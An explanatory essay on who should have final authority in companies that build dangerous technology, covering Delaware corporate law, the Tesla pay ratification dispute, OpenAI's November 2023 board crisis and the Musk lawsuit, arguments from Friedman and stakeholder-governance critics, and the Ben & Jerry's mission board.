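# Shareholders and markets or boards and mission safeguards: who should have the last word in companies that build dangerous technology

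## How companies make decisions and who can confirm or undo them

Corporate governance is the law and custom that determine who makes a company's decisions, whom those people answer to and who can reverse the decisions. Most of it developed because managers run businesses that other people paid for, and those owners want some assurance that the managers will not waste or pocket the proceeds. Companies that build dangerous technology raise a further problem because their mistakes can injure people who are not their shareholders, customers or employees. This can happen when a company releases a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system, opens a nuclear plant or puts a new aircraft into service. Some people would leave the last word on such decisions to investors and markets, and others to a board or similar body with a purpose besides profit. Both proposals start from the rules that govern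 ordinary companies.

### Who decides what

In an ordinary US corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business from day to day. The law of the state where the company incorporates sets the details. Lawyers usually begin with Delaware, which the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes as a leading jurisdiction for incorporation.

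Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's affairs or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, as the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* provides, and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, but shareholders cannot give the board orders. If they want to bring back a chief executive whom the board dismissed, they have to replace enough directors for a new board to do it. They may have to wait for the next annual meeting, since only the board, or someone named in the charter or bylaws, can call a special meeting.

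Beyond elections, shareholders vote on few things. Rodrigues (2024), in *The Hidden Logic of Shareholder Democracy*, sorts shareholder votes by function. Shareholders exercise their own will when they elect directors or amend the bylaws. They can also pass advisory resolutions that have no formal effect, for example on executive pay. They can veto fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document), but only after the board has proposed the change. And they can vet transactions in which directors or a dominant shareholder has a personal interest.

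The number of votes needed depends on the matter. An ordinary matter needs a majority of the shares at the meeting, and since a quorum is normally half the shares, Rodrigues calculates that holders of 25.1% of the stock can be enough to pass it. A merger needs a majority of all the shares in existence, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. The matters that require a shareholder vote do not include releasing a product, choosing a research programme or dismissing a chief executive.

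Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, but a company's charter can create share classes with different rights. Seitz (2024), an opinion by Delaware's chief justice, concerns Fox Corporation and Snap, whose Class A shares carry no votes. Supervoting shares carry extra votes. If a founder owns 10% of a company's shares and each carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one, the founder casts almost 53% of the votes. A charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, or move some of the board's powers to other people. Founders use these provisions to keep control, and companies use them to give a foundation or trust some power over the board.

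### What directors owe, and when courts step in

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. A director who steers a company contract to her own firm on poor terms, for example, breaches the duty of loyalty. The duty to act carefully is looser. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, courts look at how much time the directors took, what information they read and how critically, and whether they sought expert advice, and they intervene only if the directors were grossly negligent. A company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

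Courts apply this standard through the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, inform themselves and act in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. For example, if a board studies the forecasts and approves a new factory, and demand then collapses, shareholders who sue over the loss will normally fail. According to the State of Delaware, the rule exists because sensible shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failure would take too few.

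The rule gives a cautious board plenty of room. Directors who delay a profitable product because they fear a disaster that would ruin the company are making a business judgment like any other. However, they may not break the law for profit, and they must try in good faith to see that the company obeys it, a requirement that gives rise to the oversight duty. Among lawful and ethical options, they must seek the one that serves shareholders best. An ordinary board can therefore protect outsiders when it believes this is good for the company. Its legal position is weaker if it admits to sacrificing shareholders' returns for outsiders, which is one reason some AI developers have become public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other interests too.

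When directors have a conflict of interest, the business judgment rule may not apply, and they may have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company. This test is much harder to meet, which is why boards seek ratification.

### Ratification and the Tesla pay vote

To ratify a decision is to confirm it after someone has made it. In company law, the term usually refers to a shareholder vote that protects a decision from challenge in court. Shareholders must know the material facts and vote without coercion, and only the votes of disinterested shareholders, those with no personal stake in the transaction, count. The Delaware Code now protects many transactions that involve a conflict of interest if they win a majority of these votes. A deal with a controlling shareholder can also qualify if its terms made it conditional on the vote and it does not take the company private.

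The best-known recent attempt concerned Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla. In 2018 Tesla's board granted him options on up to 12% of the company's stock, in twelve instalments. Each instalment required Tesla to reach a market value target, ranging from $100 billion to $650 billion, and a revenue or profit target. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast. Tesla later met every target.

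A shareholder had meanwhile sued, and in January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, cancelled the plan. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the lower court found that Musk had controlled the negotiation over his own pay despite holding only 21.9% of the votes, and it saw no evidence that the board had bargained with him over the amount. It also found that the directors had failed to tell shareholders about their ties to Musk and about flaws in the process, so the 73% vote was not informed. Defenders of the plan read the history differently, and *Implications of Tornetta v. Musk II for Executive Compensation* (2025), a commentary on the case, describes nine months of work in which the compensation committee met formally at least ten times.

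Tesla then put the same plan to its shareholders again, with the court's opinion attached. On 13 June 2024 the plan won 72% of the disinterested votes, according to Mondaq's *Second Time's No Charm*. The directors asked the court to reverse its decision because of that vote.

In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused on four grounds to let a shareholder vote reverse the directors' loss at trial. The directors had created the new evidence themselves after losing. They had raised ratification six years into the case, too late for a defence. A shareholder vote could not by itself ratify a deal with a conflicted controller. And Tesla had misled shareholders about what their vote would achieve. The underlying disagreement was about the role of shareholders. The directors' lawyers treated them as principals and the board as their agent,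 so that shareholders could adopt any act they thought in their interest. McCormick answered that directors resemble trustees, who must follow their duties even when the people they serve would approve a breach. She also worried that few shareholders would find it worth suing if directors could lose a case and then cancel the result with a vote.

The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the plan on 19 December 2025, when it was worth more than $100 billion by the estimate of the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025). The justices held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because nobody could give Musk back six years of work, and the growth in the value of shares he already owned was no substitute for the pay he had agreed. Musk's side had offered two other grounds for reversal, one of which was shareholder ratification. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting Musk, therefore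 overstated the ruling in the title of *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025). The justices differed on whether the directors had done wrong, and they awarded the plaintiff only nominal damages.

Tesla's shareholders got the result they had twice voted for, but the court did not base its ruling on their votes, and it did not decide whether shareholders can ratify a decision after a court has ruled against it. The Delaware Code is now more favorable to companies than the rule McCormick applied. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board counts as a controller only with at least a third of the votes, which is more than Musk's 21.9%.

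### Confirmation without a vote

Formal votes are rare, and most corporate decisions are upheld or undone in other ways. According to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, unhappy shareholders have two options, to vote for a different board or to sell their shares. Selling lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of the stock that managers and staff hold. Index funds often cannot sell because they have to own the whole market, so they rely more on their votes.

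Investors can also refuse further funding to a company that spends more than it earns, or attach conditions to it. Employees can threaten to leave, which is a strong threat where a few hundred specialists are hard to replace. Customers confirm a company's decision to sell a product by buying it. These groups can make a decision unworkable even without a legal right to decide. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lawfully dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but staff and investors brought him back days later.

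Ratification in this wider sense conflates the question of who has the right to decide beforehand with the question of what counts afterwards as proof that the decision was right. The business judgment rule separates them, because courts applying it consider whether the directors were entitled to decide and followed a proper process, and ignore the outcome. Tesla's directors argued instead that the 2024 vote was better than an ordinary one because shareholders had "complete hindsight" and could judge the pay plan by actual results. But the Court of Chancery had asked whether the directors had dealt fairly when they agreed the plan, and Tesla's later growth is weak evidence of whether they had.

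Hindsight misleads most when the danger is rare and severe. Suppose a release has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a serious accident. Nineteen times out of twenty, there is no accident, the product sells, the share price rises and the people who urged delay look foolish, even if the release was reckless. A company that takes the same risk ten times has about a 40% chance of at least one accident, but its record is spotless until the first one happens. Commercial success shows that customers wanted the product and that investors expect profits, but it shows much less about a risk that has not yet caused harm. A bad outcome also does not prove that the decision was careless, a principle the business judgment rule exists to protect.

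### Harm to people who have no vote

External harm is damage to people who do not own, work for or buy from the company. Economists call it an externality. The standard example is pollution, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe whether or not they buy anything from the factory.

The ordinary system handles this kind of harm badly because the people who bear it have no vote. Directors owe them no fiduciary duty as such, and they have no shares to sell or jobs to resign. The conditions for a valid ratification do not help them either. The Delaware Code excludes the votes of shareholders who have a material interest in a transaction, but it does not count a benefit that goes to shareholders generally as such an interest. That makes sense for preventing an insider from cheating the other owners, as in the Tesla case, where everyone in the dispute had a stake in the company. But it does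 not protect outsiders when all the owners gain at their expense.

A company might expect an extra $1 billion in profit from releasing a product early, with a one-in-ten chance of causing $30 billion of damage to outsiders. On average, the release earns shareholders $1 billion and costs outsiders $3 billion. If nobody can make the company pay for the damage, fully informed, disinterested shareholders could still vote unanimously for the release.

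Companies do bear some of the damage they cause, through lawsuits, regulation, lost customers or shareholders who live near the factory. The share they bear differs between industries, and is likely to be smallest where an accident could cost more than everything the company owns, or where nobody can trace the injury to its source. A board with a mission beyond profit does not automatically solve this problem, since outsiders do not elect that board either.

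There are four main answers to who should have the last word. Advocates of shareholder control would give it to investors, because they have their own money at risk and can replace managers who fail. Others would give it to a mission body, which is a foundation, trust or set of directors with the power to put a stated purpose above investors' wishes. Supporters of founder control trust the person who built the company to understand the technology and resist market pressure, usually with the help of supervoting shares. A fourth group thinks no one inside the company should have the final say over risks to the public, and that a regulator, court or other outside authority should be able to stop the company.

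## OpenAI in November 2023: a board decision undone by staff and investors

People on both sides of the debate over who should have the last word tend to cite the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Shareholders had no vote at any point. The directors chose their own successors, and their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission.

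### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and their co-founders wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return. The directors soon realised that donations would not pay for their plans, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a critical study by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced what it called a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and offer its staff a stake, as start-ups do. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

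The nonprofit's board kept control through a chain of companies, which Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) reconstruct in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* from tax filings and OpenAI's own descriptions. The nonprofit owned a small company that had the power to run OpenAI LP as its general partner. This company also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's power therefore came from its right to manage these businesses, not from its share of ownership. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committed up to $13 billion for 49% of the operating company, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

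OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing the board's decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity.

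Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their financial interests. In large purple boxes at the top of the paperwork, OpenAI warned that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one, that investors could lose everything, and that they would be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". The agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an investment vehicle for OpenAI's backers, opens with a similar notice and is dated April 2023, seven months before the crisis. Nobody who signed could fairly claim later that OpenAI had hidden its priorities. But investors who bought in at a valuation of tens of billions of dollars evidently expected a return despite the warnings.

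### From Friday to Wednesday

The board had six members on the morning of Friday 17 November. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had eight directors in 2019, but with only six, Sutskever and the three outsiders were a majority and could act without Altman or Brockman.

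At noon Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he had lost both his job and his board seat. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that a board review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair and said he would stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people had left by evening, including research director Jakub Pachocki.

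Microsoft got only a few minutes' notice. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI and Murati, but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led a similar effort among the other investors. Altman and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board directly. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die", and one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible view of the board's duties, since the directors served a charitable purpose and the investors had agreed in writing that it took priority over their interests. But it was unlikely to reassure employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company's survival.

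The board held its position that weekend. On Sunday 19 November it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues from OpenAI, to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees (91%) signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Wired later reported that 95% had signed. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who was still a board member and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

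The directors agreed on 21 November to take Altman back, and the news was public by the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

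### What each side could withhold

No one legally overruled the board, since no court intervened and investors had no vote. The board itself named three chief executives in five days, the last of them Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, call the episode a "management coup", which is apt insofar as the managers won without any formal authority over the directors.

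The employees could put pressure on the board by threatening to quit. Such threats are usually hard to carry out because hundreds of people would have to find new jobs separately and might never work together again. Microsoft's announcement removed much of that difficulty, since the staff could now move as a group to a company that already knew their work and could afford to employ them.

OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's money and computing power. The other investors had less immediate leverage, since they could not easily withdraw what they had already invested. But OpenAI expected to need far more money from investors.

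Employees had a financial interest of their own. In September 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares. Such a sale lets staff turn their holdings into cash before the company goes public, and it was still pending when the board acted. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain from that valuation. Other legal scholars have since called employees in this position "superstakeholders".

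The employees may have been sincere despite the share sale. Carrying out their threat could also have cost them money, because their OpenAI holdings could have become worthless once everybody left. Employees had reason to sign if they admired Altman, if they distrusted him but were counting on the sale, or if they feared that the company would collapse. The number of signatures shows that the staff overwhelmingly wanted the dismissal reversed, but not why, or whether they had examined the board's complaint and found it unfounded. They could hardly have done so, because the board had published no details.

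The mission itself, and not only money, gave the directors a reason to give in. By their own account of their duties, they could have let the investors lose everything, but letting OpenAI fail would not have stopped its work. The staff would probably have continued it at Microsoft, a shareholder-owned company with no charity in control, leaving the board with full authority over a company without employees. The settlement at least left the nonprofit in charge on paper, with one of the old directors still on its board.

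The 2019 structure protected the board against investors' votes and claims for lost profits, but it offered no comparable protection against people leaving. It also gave employees a stake in the business, and therefore a reason to resist any decision that threatened its value.

### Trust, safety and the WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

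According to OpenAI, WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had hurried, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

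The summary is OpenAI's account of an investigation that OpenAI commissioned, and it appeared on the day the company declared full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. The finding that safety played no part also suited a company that sells AI products. However, the summary also supports the old board's right to act and the accuracy of its statement, which the new leadership had no obvious interest in conceding. Taylor told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith.

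Toner had already said something similar on 29 November 2023, when she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability "to effectively supervise the company" and denied that a wish to slow OpenAI down had motivated it. Fried and Reiter nevertheless treat safety as at least part of the motive. They rely on press reports that some directors thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly, and that he had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised its rival Anthropic. They admit that the directors' reasons may have been different. WilmerHale had better evidence on this point because it had the documents and the former directors' own accounts.

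Safety and trust are more closely connected than the summary suggests. If a chief executive falsely told his board that a new model had passed a safety review, the directors might object to the dishonesty without being worried about that particular model. But they could no longer rely on what he told them about any model, and a board meant to keep AI safe would have lost its main source of information. OpenAI's directors had at least one complaint of this kind, according to Fried and Reiter, who cite a Wall Street Journal report that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT only afterwards. Aprill and colleagues argue that a board that could not supervise its chief executive could not tell whether he was pursuing the charitable purpose, which it had a duty to investigate.

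In the Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley noted that senior safety-focused staff had left OpenAI after Altman's return, and argued that AI companies should not govern themselves. Both women had lost their board seats in the dispute and had a decision to defend, so their account also comes from an interested party. It agrees with WilmerHale's on the central fact, that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, but differs on whether that was reason enough to dismiss him.

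### The Musk trial

Several of these people later testified in a lawsuit about something else. Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. He alleged that they had turned a charity he had helped fund with $38 million into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement had required it to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it needed a commercial structure to pay for its computing, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They also accused Musk of trying to damage a competitor.

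The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported that Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Murati claimed that a safety review had been bypassed, while other witnesses defended Altman. Her claim matters because she ran OpenAI's research, product and safety functions in 2023, and because, if true, it would connect the directors' complaint about candour to how the company supervised risk. She had also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so she was not just repeating the old board's position. But she had since founded a competing company, and the court made no finding on whether she was right. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about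 the dangers of AI.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the deadlines differed by claim and fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk came before those dates, and he did not sue until 2024.

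The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary. They never had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose or whether Microsoft had helped them. No court has therefore ruled on the merits of OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business. The verdict also did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, which was not one of Musk's claims.

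Musk immediately said he would appeal, and complained that the ruling gave people a licence to loot charities if they kept quiet for a few years. An appeal normally has to wait until the court has decided the whole case, and his antitrust claims were still pending. To appeal sooner, he asked the judge on 19 May for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq reported after 10 August that she had not entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November 2026, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The appeal against OpenAI that some headlines announced that summer was in a separate trade secrets case (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*).

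### Correction, failed safeguard or mishandled dismissal

Critics of mission bodies argue that the people with the most at stake corrected a bad decision. The board nearly destroyed a valuable company over conduct that, according to the review, did not require dismissal. It had not investigated fully or heard Altman's side. Nine in ten employees rejected the dismissal, including the chief scientist who had helped bring it about and the executive the board had chosen to take over. Fried and Reiter add that the directors damaged their own cause, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports described as among the most safety-minded people at the company, eventually left to found competitors. They doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis.

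Some of this is persuasive. Employees knew Altman and the company far better than an outside shareholder would, and their near-unanimity is evidence about whether OpenAI could function without him. It is much weaker evidence about whether he had misled the board, which few of them could know. Employees, one very large corporate partner and a group of venture investors got the decision reversed, and nearly all of them stood to lose money if the dismissal held. None of them represented people outside the company who might be harmed by what it built. Fried and Reiter's point about the departures is also hard to prove, because Sutskever and Murati both asked for Altman's return before they left, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed under another chief executive.

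Others saw November 2023 as the first serious test of a safeguard, which failed. OpenAI had told the public, its staff and its investors that a nonprofit board would put the mission before profit. The board then used its most basic power, dismissing the chief executive, and lost most of its members for doing so. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit appeared to be the subordinate partner, since OpenAI had replaced directors who were trying to do their core duty. Aprill and colleagues thought Altman had amassed so much power within the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge.

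WilmerHale's findings support this view of the board's authority, since the directors were entitled to act and gave their true reasons. But the findings also limit it, because if the dispute was not about the safety of a product, nobody has yet seen what would happen if OpenAI's board stopped a dangerous release and explained why. Staff might back the directors then, particularly if engineers shared their fears. Even so, a board relies on the threat of dismissal to enforce all its other instructions. A chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another, and directors who remember what happened to their predecessors may hesitate to attempt one.

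A third group of observers thinks the board had every right to act but handled it badly. The record best supports this view. The directors gave the public a one-sentence, vague explanation and gave their largest partner only a few minutes' notice. Mira Murati, whom they appointed interim chief executive, soon wanted Altman back, and one of the four directors who had voted to remove him also changed sides. Fewer employees might have signed the letter calling for the board to resign if the directors had published examples of the conduct they objected to, heard Altman's response and secured Murati's agreement beforehand.

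The board may have had a reason for secrecy, though, since advance notice would have given Altman and Microsoft time to organise against it, which they later did very effectively. A better explanation also would not have changed the value of the shares that employees hoped to sell. The poor handling explains why the directors lost so quickly and completely, but a careful board might also have lost, because staff and investors could have put the same pressure on it. If OpenAI published the full WilmerHale report, it might narrow the question by showing how serious the directors' complaints were and how much of their evidence they could have shared with staff.

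OpenAI's rise in valuation, from between $80 billion and $90 billion in late 2023 to $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial, does not settle whether the staff and investors were right. Those who think the safeguard failed also expected OpenAI to grow, since their complaint was that commercial interests had taken over. Those who blame the board's methods can accept the growth as well, because a botched dismissal does not show whether Altman deserved to keep his job. It is also unknown how OpenAI would have done under Murati or Shear. The later valuation has no bearing on whether the board was right on 17 November that its chief executive had not been honest with it.

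## The case for giving shareholders the last word

Nobody outside the board could vote out OpenAI's directors, and supporters of shareholder control see this as the basic fault in its structure. They argue that someone has to be able to judge whether a board is doing its job and replace it if it isn't, even if investors are not especially wise or kind. Profit makes that judgment possible because accountants can measure it, whereas people who promise to benefit humanity can always claim to be succeeding. On this view, governments, which voters can remove, should limit the harm that companies do to outsiders.

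### Friedman's division of labour

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic case in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, which the New York Times Magazine published in 1970. He argued that a chief executive works for the owners and should run the company as they wish. This usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ordinary ethical custom.

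One of Friedman's examples was an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than is good for the company. The executive is spending shareholders' money if profits fall and customers' money if prices rise. Friedman compared this to collecting a tax and deciding how to spend it. Elections, courts and constitutional limits constrain governments when they do that, but nobody elected the executive, who got the job for being good at business. Friedman also doubted that executives would know what to do. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation may be an expert on the company's products but know little about inflation.

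Milton Friedman expected the reply that some problems are too urgent to leave to politics. He thought that people who say this have failed to persuade most of their fellow citizens and want to get undemocratically what they could not get through democratic means.

Friedman made an exception for corporations set up for a charitable purpose, such as running a hospital, whose managers should pursue that purpose instead of profit. He objected to executives who spend the owners' money on causes the owners did not choose. OpenAI's early investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, so a board that cost them money for the sake of the mission would not have wronged them in this way. But his point about democracy would still apply, because a board that withholds a useful product for fear of its effect on society is making a decision for the public, and the public did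 not choose the board.

### Directors with many duties

In 2019 the heads of 181 large US companies promised to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that such promises do little for the people they are supposed to help.

When treating employees or customers well also makes money for shareholders, directors need no new duty to do it. When these groups' interests conflict, directors have to decide whose interests count and by how much, and the promise gives them no method. They also have little reason to decide against shareholders, who elect them, and directors' pay often depends on the share price. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies that had joined the 2019 statement who had approved the decision, and only one of the 48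 that answered said its board had. A board would normally want to approve a real change in the company's purpose, so the chief executives probably didn't expect to run their businesses differently.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also thought the promises could do damage. If a company's profits fall by $200 million, a chief executive who answers only for profit has to explain the drop. One with wider duties can say the money protected jobs or helped a town, and shareholders will struggle to tell whether this is true or an excuse for poor management. Voters and legislators may also feel less need for laws to protect workers or the environment, because they believe companies already protect them.

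Supporters of mission bodies can accept most of this. If directors favour shareholders because shareholders choose and pay them, one remedy is to have someone else choose them. Fried and Reiter's 2026 study is an argument against that remedy.

### Agents without principals

An agent acts for a principal, who can normally reward the agent for good work and dismiss them for bad work. Shareholders have roughly this relationship with a board. Members of a mission body are supposed to act for society, but society can neither reward nor dismiss them, and they usually choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter therefore call them "agents without principals".

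A company cannot easily make up for this with money. It can pay an ordinary director in shares, which gain value if the business does well. It has no similar way to reward members for benefiting humanity, because people disagree about what the benefits are and some would take decades to appear, so it has to rely on the members' conscience and judgment.

Most critics expect a mission body to do too little, because its members will give in to the kind of pressure that investors, Microsoft and staff put on OpenAI's board. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen but add that a mission body may also do too much. Members whom nobody can dismiss may continue a policy after its costs have become unreasonable, or fail to foresee how others will respond to it.

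A mission body exists to give up some profit for something else, so investors' losses alone do not count as failure in this argument. Fried and Reiter say the arrangement has clearly failed when the body's members hurt investors and also defeat their own mission, which they call "double trouble". They judge the outcome against the mission as the members understood it, so they do not have to decide whether the mission was a good one.

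They know of only three companies that took investors' money and gave a mission body the power to override investors in a serious conflict: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey, which a charitable trust controls, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, because the trust and the foundation depend on the companies' profits to pay for their work. They also leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors. They find double trouble at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic has avoided it so far, perhaps because a large enough majority of its stockholders can remove its trust's powers.

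### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran the ice cream company for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to give the company an eleven-member board. Nine seats went to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of their own group. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and brand integrity, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

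For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. According to the board, Unilever in 2008 dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the directors objected.

The public dispute was about Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there since the late 1980s, and also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Activists had pressed the board since about 2014 to end those sales. In July 2021, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, the board decided over Unilever's objections not to renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added to the public announcement that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the directors publicly disowned that statement. Israeli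 law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so Fried and Reiter believe the brand could leave the territories only by leaving Israel.

In response to the decision, at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities under laws against boycotting Israel, and Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive to end the boycott, and joined Unilever's board in July 2022. By then Unilever had settled with Zinger, giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

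They sued Unilever over the transfer in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised, among other things, $5 million over two years for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent. It rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejections reasonable. That November the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked the donations and stopped it from speaking publicly about Israel.

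In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Fried and Reiter say the spin-off means the directors can never again hurt Unilever and its investors. Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever had kept 19.9% of Magnum, so their claim is slightly too strong.

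In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the 2024 lawsuit, including the charge that the owner had censored the brand's political statements, but kept the claims about payments and governance (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The court still has to decide whether Magnum was entitled to force the independent directors out. Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and plans to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen considers the appointments improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement.

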